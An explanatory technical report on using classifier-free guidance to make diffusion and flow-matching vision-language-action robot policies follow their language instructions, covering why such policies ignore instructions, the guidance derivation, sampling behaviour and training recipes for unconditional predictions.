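# Classifier-free guidance on language instructions in diffusion and flow-matching robot policies

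## How these policies use an instruction, and why they can ignore it

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy, usually built on a pretrained vision-language model, that maps camera images and a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove" to actions. Many VLAs generate those actions by diffusion or flow matching, which are also used to generate images. Classifier-free guidance, which also comes from image generation, is a way to make such a model follow its instruction more closely. The policy makes one prediction with the instruction and one without it, and the sampler enlarges the difference between them. Roboticists use it because a VLA can score well on a standard benchmark while acting mostly on what the camera shows.

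### From instruction to action

Each call to a VLA produces an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk before the policy receives new images. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) lists the default number of actions executed per chunk for ten VLAs, which ranges from 7 to 50. At 20 actions per second, the robot would act for 0.35 to 2.5 seconds before the policy receives new images.

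Flow matching produces the chunk out of random noise. During training, the algorithm takes a chunk A from a human demonstration, draws noise ε of the same shape, picks a flow time τ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

x_τ = (1 − τ)·A + τ·ε

The result is the clean action at τ = 0 and pure noise at τ = 1. The network receives this noisy action, τ, the images o and the instruction ℓ, and outputs a velocity v. The loss is the squared distance between v and the training target ε − A, which is the noise minus the clean action.

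Generation runs the mixture backwards in N steps:

1. Draw random noise x and set τ = 1.
2. Compute the velocity v(x, τ, o, ℓ).
3. Replace x by x − v/N and lower τ by 1/N.
4. Return to step 2 until τ reaches 0. What remains in x is the action chunk.

N is typically small. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) reports ten steps for its guided version of π0.5, a flow-matching VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. If the action were a single number with the demonstrated value 0.2 and x started at a noise value of 1.0, the ideal velocity would be 0.8, so each of ten steps would subtract 0.08 and x would end at 0.2. Real demonstrations differ, so there is rarely one correct velocity. A network that minimises squared error then outputs the average of all the targets compatible with its inputs.

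Diffusion policies differ slightly in that the network commonly estimates the noise itself, and a schedule sets how much of it to remove at each step. In *Conditioning Matters*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) treat diffusion and flow matching as cases of one framework. They also run time in the opposite direction, with noise at 0 and the clean action at 1, which flips the sign of the velocity. Both conventions appear in the literature.

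The instruction enters through the vision-language model. A tokenizer splits the sentence into text tokens, an image encoder turns camera images into visual tokens, and the model processes them together. The action network attends to the resulting features at every step of the loop. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu et al., 2026) reports that in π0 (the predecessor of π0.5) and Nvidia's GR00T models, this network typically receives the features of all the input tokens. The words can therefore change the velocity at every step, but they make up a small part of the input. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) puts the usual count at dozens of text tokens and hundreds or thousands of visual ones. A low count doesn't by itself mean low influence, because attention can put as much weight on one token as on a thousand, but nothing in the architecture guarantees that the text gets any weight.

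### Why reading the instruction may earn nothing

Robot demonstrations mostly come from an operator who repeats one task in one scene. In such data, according to Lian and colleagues, a cabinet in view almost always comes with the instruction "open the cabinet". *π0* (2024) argues for pre-training on varied data from many tasks and robots before fine-tuning or prompting for a particular task. The pre-training data may well show several tasks per scene, but the fine-tuning set often does not.

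Suppose the images fully determine the instruction. The best conditional prediction, made with images and instruction, is the average of ε − A over all demonstrations that match x_τ, o and ℓ. The best unconditional prediction, made from the same images and the same noisy action but without the instruction, is the average over all demonstrations that match x_τ and o. If every scene has one task, these are the same demonstrations, and the averages coincide:

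E[ε − A | x_τ, o, ℓ] = E[ε − A | x_τ, o]

More generally, reading the instruction can lower a network's training loss by at most the mean squared difference between these two best predictions. Suppose a bowl is in the middle of a table, and the action is +1 for moving it right and −1 for moving it left. At τ = 1, the noisy action contains no information about the direction. If half the demonstrations go each way, the best a network can do without the instruction is predict the average action, 0, which adds a squared error of 1. If 95% go right, the average is 0.9 and the extra error is 0.19. If all of them go right, the extra error is zero, so the network can ignore the instruction without raising its training loss.

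Lian and colleagues state the same limit in terms of information. The information that instruction and action share once the images are known cannot exceed the uncertainty about the instruction given the images:

I(ℓ; a | o) ≤ H(ℓ | o)

When the scene alone reveals the task, the right-hand side is close to zero. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) attributes the poor language following of policies trained on LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark, to this low conditional entropy. Fang and colleagues use the term "vision shortcut" for the resulting behavior, in which the policy chooses its task from the scene instead of the instruction.

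The argument shows that a policy *can* ignore its instruction without increasing its training loss, not that it will. When either of two cues is enough to identify the task, the loss doesn't favor one over the other. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a test of which cue a policy uses. Xie and Alanwar fine-tuned OpenVLA, a VLA with a pretrained language pathway, on tasks that all share one scene, and added a colored square to a corner of every training image, with one color per task. The policy should have been able to identify the task from the image alone, yet when the square and the instruction disagreed, it completed the instructed task in 92% of trials, against 93% for a control policy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, it completed the task indicated by the square in only 7 to 8% of trials. Xie and Alanwar's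 explanation is that the pretrained language pathway already fitted the data, which left no error from which to learn the square. Their training was fairly light (about 15,000 steps of low-rank fine-tuning), so a longer run might end differently. Still, the result suggests that when cues are redundant, a policy relies on the one that fits the data first, which in ordinary robot data is often the layout of the scene.

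A policy may also learn to ignore an instruction that is not redundant. Dong and colleagues show that if a network cannot tell its conditions apart, the training objective reduces to fitting the overall distribution of actions, which they call loss collapse. In their example, the instructions are "move it to the left" and "move it to the right", and the collapsed policy picks a direction according to how often each occurs in the training data. They argue that the collapse reinforces itself, because the less the network uses the condition, the less training pushes it to interpret the condition.

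### What happens without the instruction

LIBERO allows a direct test of the redundancy argument because its four suites differ in how much the instruction adds. Each suite has ten tasks, with 50 demonstrations and 50 official starting states per task. According to *NS-VLA* (2026), Spatial varies the layout around identical objects, Object varies the target object, Goal varies the goal within a fixed scene, and Long chains two to four elementary actions. Fang and colleagues removed the instruction at test time for three publicly released policies that were already fine-tuned on LIBERO. The table gives success rates in percent.

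| Policy | Input | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | images and instruction | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | images only | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 |
| π0.5 | images and instruction | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| π0.5 | images only | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 |
| π0 | images and instruction | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 | 94.2 |
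| π0 | images only | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 |

OpenVLA-OFT loses 0.2 points on Object. Each Object task pairs its target with its own arrangement of other items, so the policy can tell from the layout which item to fetch. OpenVLA-OFT computes the action chunk directly by regression rather than by diffusion or flow matching, so vision shortcuts are not limited to policies that generate actions from noise.

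Every policy's success rate falls on Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene and the images don't show which task the experimenter wants. A policy that always performs the same task would succeed in one trial out of ten, which is almost exactly the score of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. π0 scores lower, at 3.4%. When Xie and Alanwar replaced the instruction with gibberish or an empty string, OpenVLA-OFT executed a default task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it, and succeeded only when that was the correct task.

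In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran their own blank-instruction test of OpenVLA-OFT and reported significant degradation only on Long. That is hard to reconcile with the 10.0% on Goal, or with the 10 to 13% that Xie and Alanwar measured there with unreadable instructions. A scene with ten tasks should also produce a collapse on Goal, so the collapse looks like the safer finding.

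Results on the same suite show that these policies can use language. Ide and colleagues gave eight VLAs the instruction for a Goal task other than the scheduled one. The policies completed the instructed task in 75.8 to 98.8% of trials and the scheduled task in none. With an empty instruction, they succeeded in 0 to 9.2% of trials. The policies learned to choose the task from the instruction when the training scenes didn't determine it.

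### Reading the scores

The three policies' average scores without an instruction do not establish that π0 depends on language far more than OpenVLA-OFT does. I(ℓ; a | o) is a property of the data, and all three policies learned LIBERO tasks, in which the scene alone usually identifies what to do. A low score without the instruction may mean only that the blank input is unfamiliar and disrupts the network, whatever the missing words meant. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something" and found that π0 succeeded in 43.4% of Object trials and 30.2% of Long trials, compared with the 26.8% and 15.6% that Fang and colleagues measured with no instruction. Neither input names a task, so the difference is consistent with this explanation, although the test set-ups may differ in other ways.

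Training a policy without language from the start avoids the problem of unfamiliar input. Lian and colleagues did this in three pilot experiments with a model that joins the vision-language model Qwen3-VL to a GR00T-style action network. On three LIBERO suites, the policy trained on images alone scored close to its counterpart trained with instructions: 90.2% against 97.8% on Spatial, 99.6% against 98.8% on Object, and 86.0% against 92.0% on Long. On Goal it scored 9.8% against 97.4%. The images therefore contain nearly everything a policy needs for three of the four suites, and a lack of visual information cannot explain π0's weak scores without an instruction.

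Their pilot on RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks, averaged 44.6% success over 24 tabletop tasks without language and 47.8% with it. At 50 trials per task, sampling error alone makes that difference uncertain by about two points. A small average gap can also hide tasks where the instruction matters a lot. On the four tasks that start with an object on a plate, success was 58.5% with language and 42.0% without it, while on the six that end with closing a door or drawer, the policy without language did slightly better, at 54.0% against 50.3%.

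For the remaining pilot, Lian and colleagues trained policies with and without language on BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, two collections of real-robot demonstrations in varied settings. They tested the policies in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the training images. The vision-only policy reached a training loss of 0.13, against 0.08 with language. They regard the two losses as comparable, which seems generous, since 0.13 is about 60% higher and the instruction evidently helped the policy fit the data. The difference was clearer in SimplerEnv, where the vision-only policy almost never succeeded and the policy with language averaged 55.2% success. Visual cues that predict the task in one set of scenes may not predict it in another.

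These experiments all measure how well a policy performs without an instruction. They don't show how much it uses an instruction it is given, because a policy could follow every instruction it receives and still do the obvious task when it receives none. Testing this use requires an instruction that conflicts with what the scene suggests. Fang and colleagues' LIBERO-CF benchmark uses such counterfactual instructions, which are feasible requests in familiar scenes that differ from the task trained there. Xie and Alanwar's instruction swaps on the Object suite reveal a difference between two policies that the removal scores would not have predicted. OpenVLA-OFT completed the newly instructed task in 0 to 1% of trials and the scene's usual task in 97 to 100%. π0.5 completed the instructed task in 28%, the usual one in 30%, and neither in 42%, so the new instruction often disrupted its usual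 behavior without getting it to complete the new task.

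## The guidance formula and what it can amplify

When Xie and Alanwar gave π0.5 the instruction for a different object, the policy completed the new task in 28% of trials, so the instruction affected its actions, but often too little. Classifier-free guidance enlarges that effect by multiplying the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions by a guidance scale w at every generation step.

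### From Bayes' theorem to the guided velocity

Bayes' theorem links the probability of a noisy action x under an instruction to how well x identifies that instruction. For images o and instruction ℓ,

p(ℓ | x, o) = p(x | o, ℓ) · p(ℓ | o) / p(x | o)

Taking the logarithm turns the products into sums. Taking the gradient with respect to x then removes p(ℓ | o), which does not depend on x:

∇ log p(ℓ | x, o) = ∇ log p(x | o, ℓ) − ∇ log p(x | o)

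Each gradient on the right is a score, the direction in which the probability of x increases fastest. The conditional score minus the unconditional score is therefore the direction in which x becomes better evidence for the instruction. A classifier that predicted the instruction from the images and the noisy action would supply the same gradient. The method is called "classifier-free" because it computes this gradient from two of the policy's own predictions.

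To give the instruction more weight, the sampler adds this gradient w times instead of once:

s_guided = s_uncond + w · (s_cond − s_uncond)

The formula gives the ordinary policy at w = 1 and a policy that ignores the instruction at w = 0. When w is above 1, it moves the output further in the instruction's direction than the ordinary policy would.

A flow-matching policy outputs velocities, not scores, but one follows from the other. Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, use a noise schedule that matches flow time τ as defined above, and in it the velocity is

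v = −(x + τ·s) / (1 − τ)

The x term is the same with and without the instruction, so it cancels in the difference:

v_cond − v_uncond = −τ/(1 − τ) · ∇ log p(ℓ | x, o)

The minus sign is there because the sampler subtracts the velocity. Since the relation is linear and the weights w and 1 − w add up to 1, combining velocities has the same effect as combining scores:

v_guided = v_uncond + w · (v_cond − v_uncond)

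With guidance, the policy makes two predictions at each sampling step from the same images and noisy action, one with the real instruction and one with a null instruction, such as empty text. The sampler combines them and otherwise proceeds as before.

The difference between the predictions, or language gap, is easier to picture in terms of actions. Let Â be the average clean action that the network expects, given its inputs. The velocity is then (x − Â)/τ, and the guided velocity corresponds to

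Â_guided = Â_uncond + w · (Â_cond − Â_uncond)

So guidance draws a line from the action expected without the instruction to the action expected with it, and continues along that line.

All of this assumes exact predictions. Ho and Salimans (2022), who introduced the method in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, point out that a neural network's outputs need not be the gradient of any function, so the difference between two learned predictions is not, in general, the gradient of any classifier. They also note that a classifier obtained by inverting a generative model with Bayes' theorem is not guaranteed to be a good one. Bayes' theorem motivates the guidance rule, but whether the rule works for a given network has to be tested.

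### Two cups

Suppose there are two cups on a table, and most of the robot's training demonstrations in such scenes show the left one being picked up. Without an instruction, the policy picks up the right cup with probability 0.1. With the instruction "pick up the right cup", the probability is 0.3. The instruction triples the probability, but the robot still takes the wrong cup in seven trials out of ten.

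Applying the exponent w to the probabilities of finished actions defines the tilted distribution:

p_w(A) ∝ p_cond(A)^w · p_uncond(A)^(1−w)

By Bayes' theorem this equals p(A | o) · p(ℓ | A, o)^w up to a constant, so w counts how many times the evidence for the instruction enters. For a choice between two cups, the odds multiply:

odds_w = odds_uncond · (odds_cond / odds_uncond)^w

The odds of the right cup are 1/9 without the instruction and 3/7 with it, a ratio of about 3.86. Each unit increase in w multiplies the odds by this ratio. The probability of the right cup rises from 0.30 at w = 1 to 0.46 at w = 1.5, 0.62 at w = 2 and 0.86 at w = 3. It passes one half at about w = 1.63, where 3.86^w = 9.

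### From images to robots, and two ways to write the scale

In the original form of guidance, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) trained a classifier on noisy images and added its gradient to the score of an image model. Ho and Salimans removed the need for a classifier by training a single network that sometimes receives a null label instead of the true one, so it learns to predict both with and without the label. The effect on images can be large. In an example from the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), guidance at w = 1.5 lowers the FID (a distance between generated and real images, lower being better) of the image model DiT-XL/2 from 9.62 to 2.27. *Guided Flows for Generative Modeling and Decision Making* (2023) adapted the rule to the velocities of flow matching.

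Żołna, Cabi and colleagues (2024), in *GATS*, brought it to agents that follow written instructions. Their agents choose among discrete action tokens, so they mixed logits, the unnormalized log-probabilities that the network assigns to the tokens:

l_guided = l_cond + λ · (l_cond − l_uncond), with λ = 0.5

For a single token, this samples exactly from the tilted distribution at w = 1.5. If choosing a cup took one token, the policy in the example would pick the right cup with probability 0.46. Sampling is not exact for a sequence of tokens, because the softmax renormalizes the probabilities at each token.

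Żołna and colleagues masked the instruction in 2% of training examples to obtain the unconditional logits. They tested the agents on Language-Table, a simulated table on which a robot arm pushes eight blocks of different shapes and colors. A typical instruction is "push the blue triangle to the top left corner", and one scene allows several such requests. Guidance raised the success rate from 83.2% to 89.0% for an agent built on an image model, from 73.6% to 76.8% for one built on a video model, and from 75.0% to 75.6% for one built on a fine-tuned version of the video model. Each figure comes from 500 episodes, so the standard error of a difference is two to three points, and only the image-based agent's gain is clearly more than chance.

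In *ACG*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) write the guidance rule for flow-matching VLAs with language as the only condition removed, so the images stay in both predictions. They warn that this guidance often makes VLAs unstable, because small changes in wording can greatly change the distribution of actions. *Habilis-β* (2026), a flow-matching VLA, masks only the instruction during training and offers guidance as an option at inference. Fang and colleagues apply the same formula to finished action chunks instead of velocities.

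These works do not all write the scale in the same way, and it is easy to misread one for another. This report's w multiplies the gap, starting from the unconditional prediction. The other convention starts from the conditional prediction and adds λ times the gap:

v_guided = (1 + λ) · v_cond − λ · v_uncond, so w = 1 + λ

Fang and colleagues use the first form, with the symbol ω. Żołna and colleagues and Park and colleagues use the second, with λ. Ho and Salimans also use the second form but call the scale w, so their w = 0 is the unguided model. The scale s in *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) is equivalent to λ, since it is 0 for the conditional distribution and −1 for the unconditional one. Because papers use the same symbol for different scales, a reader has to check which value gives the ordinary policy. If that value is 0, adding 1 gives the w of the first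 form.

The mistake matters most at small scales. A reported scale of 1 leaves the two-cup policy at 0.30 if the scale is w, but gives a tilted probability of 0.62 if it is λ. At a scale of 3, the two readings give 0.86 and 0.96. Park and colleagues run time in the opposite direction, but this doesn't affect the conversion because it changes the sign of both velocities.

### When there is nothing to amplify

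The result in the two-cup example depends on the ratio of 3.86. If the policy picked the right cup with probability 0.1 whether or not it received the instruction, the ratio would be 1, and no guidance scale could help because 1 raised to any power is still 1. In the velocity form, v_cond − v_uncond would be zero, so multiplying it by w would have no effect.

Training can lead to this limit when the scene alone reveals the task. As Lian and colleagues express it using Bayes' theorem, the action then adds almost no evidence about the instruction, so p(ℓ | a, o) ≈ p(ℓ | o), and therefore π(a | o, ℓ) ≈ p(a | o). The log ratio of these last two distributions is the pointwise mutual information between action and instruction. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that the conditional and unconditional scores of VLAs nearly coincide when the language signal is weak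 or visual features overpower it.

The derivation only covers instructions that occur in the data, though. If every demonstration in a scene shows the robot picking up the left cup, the data determine how the policy should respond there to "pick up the left cup" but not to "pick up the right cup". The policy may still respond to this counterfactual instruction because of its pretraining or what it learned in other scenes. Guidance on counterfactual instructions depends on this sensitivity, which may be substantial in one policy and absent in another with the same benchmark score.

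Guidance can make a policy choose the right cup more often, but it helps little when the policy is only weakly sensitive to the instruction. If the instruction raises the probability of the right cup only from 0.10 to 0.12, the tilted probability does not reach one half until w is about 10.7. If the policy misreads the instruction and the probability falls from 0.10 to 0.05, guidance at w = 3 lowers it further, to about 0.01. An action that the policy never produces with the instruction has p_cond = 0 and keeps probability zero at every positive w, so guidance cannot teach the policy how to grasp the cup.

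A nonzero gap is no guarantee either. Both predictions contain errors, and their difference contains the difference of those errors, which w multiplies along with everything else. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance of Flow Matching via Manifold Projection*, make this precise by comparing the guided velocity with the ideal conditional velocity that a perfect network would output. If w* is the scale that brings the two closest together, then

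‖v_guided − v_ideal‖² = (error left at w*) + (w* − w)² · ‖v_cond − v_uncond‖²

When the gap is zero, the last term is zero for every w, so guidance cannot change the remaining error. A badly chosen guidance scale can cause a large error when the gap is large.

This decomposition also suggests a different reason to set w above 1. In the Bayesian account, w > 1 counts the instruction more than once. Cai and colleagues instead treat guidance as a way to approximate the ideal conditional velocity, so w* would be 1 for a perfect network and higher for one that reacts too weakly to the instruction. Their account seems to fit robots better, since a person who asks for the right cup wants it every time.

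We can compute the best scale, w*, for the two cups. Let the action be +1 for the right cup and −1 for the left. At pure noise, the policy's expected action is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 without the instruction and 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 with it. If people who hear "right" always take the right cup, the ideal action is +1, so w* = (1 + 0.8)/(−0.4 + 0.8) = 4.5. But w* changes during generation, and computing it requires the ideal velocity, which is unknown. Cai and colleagues therefore try to shrink the gap term during sampling instead of finding w*.

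### Why guided samples miss the tilted distribution

The probabilities of 0.46, 0.62 and 0.86 belong to the tilted distribution, but a sampler that follows the guided velocity draws from a different one, even if the network is perfect. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) explain why in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*. Diffusion and flow matching work because the scores at all noise levels belong to one process that gradually adds noise to the data. Sampling from the tilted distribution would require the scores obtained by tilting first and then adding noise. Guidance instead adds noise to the conditional and unconditional distributions separately and then tilts the results, which gives a different distribution at every intermediate noise level.

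Guidance extrapolates expected actions along a straight line, whereas tilting multiplies odds, so the two give different results in the two-cup example. At w = 2 and pure noise, the guided expected action is −0.8 + 2 · 0.4 = 0, which favors neither cup. The tilted distribution has an expected action of 0.62 − 0.38, or about +0.25. A noisy action that starts at exactly 0 stays there throughout, because the midpoint gives no information about the cup. Actions that start above 0 end at the right cup, and those that start below 0 end at the left. The noise is symmetric, so the robot picks each cup half the time at w = 2, whereas the tilted distribution is evenly split at w = 1.63.

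Solving the sampling equation numerically for other scales gives the following probabilities of choosing the right cup. The calculation assumes exact predictions, many small steps and a single possible action per cup. The distance between the cups does not affect these probabilities.

| w | λ | Tilted distribution | Following the guided velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
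| 2 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.65 |

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived an exact expression for what a deterministic guided sampler produces:

p_guided(A) ∝ p_cond(A)^w · p_uncond(A)^(1−w) · exp(−½ · w(w − 1) · ∫ g² ‖s_cond − s_uncond‖² dt)

The integral runs along the path that ends at A, and g² is the rate at which the noising process adds noise. For w > 1, the extra factor penalizes paths through regions where the two predictions differ strongly. In the two-cup example, they differ most at noisy actions that already lean somewhat to the right. Paths to the right cup have to cross that region, which fits the shortfall in the table.

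The mismatch can also make guidance stronger. Bradley and Nakkiran solved a case in which the unconditional distribution is a Gaussian with variance 2 and the conditional one has the same mean and variance 1. Tilting gives a variance of 2/(w + 1), which is 0.5 at w = 3. The deterministic sampler gives 2^(1−w), or 0.25, and one that adds fresh noise at every step gives about 0.39. Both results are more concentrated than the tilted distribution, and they differ from each other, though they would agree without guidance. For the noisy sampler, they proved that in the limit of small steps, guidance is equivalent to alternating an ordinary denoising step for the conditional distribution with a small random correction toward a tilted distribution with exponent 2w − 1. The theorem does not directly describe flow-matching policies, because their sampling loop adds no fresh noise.

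Guided samples also deviate from the tilted distribution when outputs are discrete, if generation takes several steps. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) found this deviation at every positive guidance scale, where 0 means no guidance.

The deviation can also remove valid options. Jiang and Ma tested their expression on ten points on a circle, four of which were twice as probable as the others under the condition. Tilting would keep those four equally likely at any w. In 200,000 guided samples, the rarest of the four came up 0.67 times as often as the most common at w = 3, and 0.10 times as often at w = 9. Jin and colleagues reach a related conclusion for conditional distributions with one strong and one weak mode. Early in generation, when the noisy action carries little information, guidance pulls samples toward an enlarged average of the modes, and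 fewer samples later reach the weaker mode. A policy that usually grasps a cup by the handle and occasionally by the rim might then stop using the rim, even where the handle is out of reach. Jin and colleagues' proof assumes that the unconditional distribution is a single bell curve, so it does not apply to the two-cup policy, whose unconditional distribution is heavily weighted toward one cup.

Guidance does not improve every sample. In experiments with an image model, *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) measured how confidently a classifier recognized the requested class. Guidance improved an average of this confidence, but some samples got worse at every scale tested. A guided robot policy may likewise follow instructions more often overall but fail in some trials where the unguided policy would have succeeded.

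With exact predictions, the two-cup policy always reaches for one of the cups. This no longer holds if the unconditional prediction is too coarse to separate them. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) solves a case in which the conditional distribution has two humps, at −3 and +3, and the unconditional distribution has one, at 0. Guidance multiplies each hump's distance from the center by w, then shifts weight back toward the sample that the process would produce from zero noise. At w = 3, the paper's formula puts typical samples near ±8, far outside the original range. Pfrommer and colleagues consider this the more realistic model for images, where unconditional samples are visibly worse than conditional ones. If it also holds for robot actions, a strongly guided gripper could reach past the requested cup,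 and a better unconditional prediction would help prevent this.

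## Training a policy to act without its instruction

Guidance needs an unconditional prediction, which an ordinary VLA has not learned to make because all its training examples included an instruction. Developers commonly get this prediction in one of three ways. They can remove the instruction from some training examples so that one network learns to predict both with and without it, train a second policy on images alone, or give the ordinary policy an empty instruction and use whatever it predicts. The guidance formula is the same in each case, but the results can be very different.

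### Language dropout

Language dropout replaces the instruction with a null instruction ∅ in a random share p of the training examples. The rest of the training step doesn't change, so the loss becomes a weighted sum:

L = (1 − p) · E‖v(x_τ, τ, o, ℓ) − (ε − A)‖² + p · E‖v(x_τ, τ, o, ∅) − (ε − A)‖²

The null instruction contains no information about the task, so the second term trains the unconditional prediction. A network with enough capacity could minimise both terms at once, and p would then affect only how many examples train each prediction. Fine-tuning for 30,000 steps with batches of 32 uses 960,000 examples. Of these, 96,000 train the unconditional prediction when p = 0.1, but only 19,200 do when p = 0.02.

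Instruction dropout trains a single network to predict actions both with and without the instruction. Some of its errors are the same in both predictions and cancel when one is subtracted from the other. A policy already trained without dropout needs further fine-tuning before it can use the method. Because both predictions use the same weights, training on examples without an instruction risks changing how the policy acts when it has one.

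Part of this effect can be calculated from the earlier example, in which 95% of demonstrations move a bowl to the right and ignoring the instruction adds 0.19 to the loss. At p = 0.2, this penalty applies to four examples in five and averages 0.152, so most of the training incentive to use the instruction remains.

A second effect could be larger. If every scene has only one task, the network can fit the examples without an instruction only by recognising the task from the scene, which is the vision shortcut. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't necessarily teach that shortcut. In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, OpenVLA mostly ignored the colored squares, probably because its language pathway had already fitted the data. With dropout, the language pathway can't fit the examples that have no instruction, so they always leave some error that a visual cue can reduce. This is a conjecture, but it suggests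 that dropout is riskiest on the same data that make guidance necessary.

### Rates and null instructions

Published rates of instruction dropout range from 2% to 20%. Żołna and colleagues used the lowest rate for their Language-Table agents. Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026) used 20% in *Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates*, where they fine-tuned the flow-matching VLA FLOWER for 50 epochs. They set the guidance scale to 1.5 for placing a can in a bin, 2.0 for steering between pillars and for putting a cup on a coaster, and 1.0, which means no guidance, for inserting a charger. Their data suit dropout well. For example, the can task has 400 demonstrations, 100 for each of four regions of the same bin, so the starting image doesn't reveal which region the instruction names.

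*Habilis-β* uses a learned null token and writes the dropout probability as a symbol, p_masked, in its description of training. Before learning any tasks, the model also trains on play data, which are recordings of people operating the robot freely without task labels. The unconditional prediction can use this data because it needs no instructions. However, the derivation from Bayes' theorem assumes that both predictions describe the same demonstrations. If people move differently when they play than when they carry out a task, the language gap includes that difference, and guidance enlarges it. *Habilis-β* reports that stronger guidance often makes the robot move faster as well as follow the instruction more closely. Slower motion in the play data could explain the increase in speed, although nobody has tested this. The paper also concludes that current robot datasets make it hard to learn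 a strong unconditional prediction, and that some tasks go best with guidance switched off.

*Thinking VLA* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate dropout scheme. Its model writes a short plan, predicts an image of the next state, and then generates actions. In training, 90% of examples are complete, 5% lack the instruction, and 5% lack both the instruction and one of two encodings of the current image. The incomplete examples train only the image prediction, and guidance is applied only to that prediction. The action network therefore never learns to act without an instruction, so the scheme provides little evidence about guiding actions. The plan also stays in the input when the instruction is missing, and it can still reveal the task because the model wrote it after reading the instruction.

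*VQActFlow* (2026) describes the standard recipe with a learned null embedding. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (2026) replaces the encoding of the entire observation with the null condition. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) drops both language and images. The table shows how these recipes differ.

| Work | Removed in training | Share of examples | Null input | Guided output |
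|---|---|---|---|---|
| Żołna and colleagues | instruction | 0.02 | masked instruction | action tokens |
| Lu and colleagues | instruction, alone or with an image encoding | 0.05 each | omitted tokens | predicted image only |
| *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* | whole observation encoding | 0.1 | 64 learned tokens | actions |
| Sun and colleagues | instruction | 0.2 | dropped language input | actions |
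| *Habilis-β* | instruction | p_masked | learned token | actions |
| *VQActFlow* | conditioning input | p_drop | learned embedding | codes for action chunks |
| Liang and colleagues | language and images | not stated | not stated | actions |

None of these works compares several dropout rates on the same robot task, so 0.1 or 0.2 is a convention rather than a measured optimum. The form of the null instruction matters mainly for policies that were trained without instruction dropout. Any VLA can accept empty text, which Park and colleagues use in their version of the formula, but a learned token has no meaning until the network is trained with it.

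### A second policy, or no extra training

Training a separate vision-only policy leaves the original VLA unchanged. Fang and colleagues trained one for each VLA they tested, using that VLA's fine-tuning recipe without the language input. For π0 and π0.5, they removed the language tokens and fine-tuned the base model for 30,000 steps. For OpenVLA-OFT, they kept the prompt template and left the instruction empty. The vision-only policy supplies the unconditional prediction, and the original VLA supplies the conditional one.

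Training took about three hours on eight H100 GPUs for LIBERO and one hour for the real-robot data. GPU memory use for π0.5 rose from 8.5 to 16.5 GB because the robot's computer has to hold two models. A low-rank adapter on top of the original policy's weights could in principle avoid most of that increase.

The outputs of two separately trained networks also differ for reasons unrelated to language. If e is the part of the difference not caused by the instruction, guidance adds (w − 1) · e to the ordinary policy's output. This is 0.5e at w = 1.5, the scale Fang and colleagues chose for π0.5, and 2e at w = 3, the scale they chose for OpenVLA-OFT.

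The training-free method runs the ordinary VLA a second time with the language input removed and needs no extra memory. With the two predictions running in parallel, the time to produce a chunk rose from 80 to 127 milliseconds, close to the 133 milliseconds of the version with a separate policy.

A policy that was never trained on an empty instruction may not produce the average behavior for the scene when given one. π0.5 seems to work fairly well in this case. Fang and colleagues plotted its grasp locations in 50 trials per condition, and without an instruction most grasps were still around the object from the scene's training task. π0 completes far fewer of its usual tasks without an instruction, so its empty-instruction output is probably a worse substitute for a vision-only policy.

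### A comparison on π0.5

Fang and colleagues compared all three approaches on two suites of LIBERO-CF, their benchmark of counterfactual instructions. CF-Spatial has 15 tasks whose targets were only background objects during training, and CF-Long has 10 multi-step tasks with new targets. They ran 50 trials per task. The grounding rate is the share of trials in which the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, whether or not the robot finishes the task. Each cell below gives the percentage for the instructed task, then the percentage for the task the policy learned in that scene. The two grounding percentages can total more than 100 because the gripper may touch both objects.

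| Source of the two predictions | CF-Spatial grounding | CF-Spatial success | CF-Long grounding | CF-Long success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary π0.5, no guidance | 39.3 / 61.3 | 24.4 / 56.9 | 51.6 / 58.4 | 15.8 / 50.4 |
| One network trained with language dropout | 9.5 / 89.3 | 3.7 / 86.5 | 34.0 / 83.1 | 2.7 / 71.3 |
| Ordinary π0.5 for both (training-free) | 52.0 / 45.3 | 27.3 / 33.3 | 60.7 / 56.7 | 20.9 / 36.7 |
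| Ordinary π0.5 and a low-rank vision-only policy | 52.3 / 47.5 | 27.7 / 37.1 | 64.9 / 59.6 | 26.4 / 41.6 |
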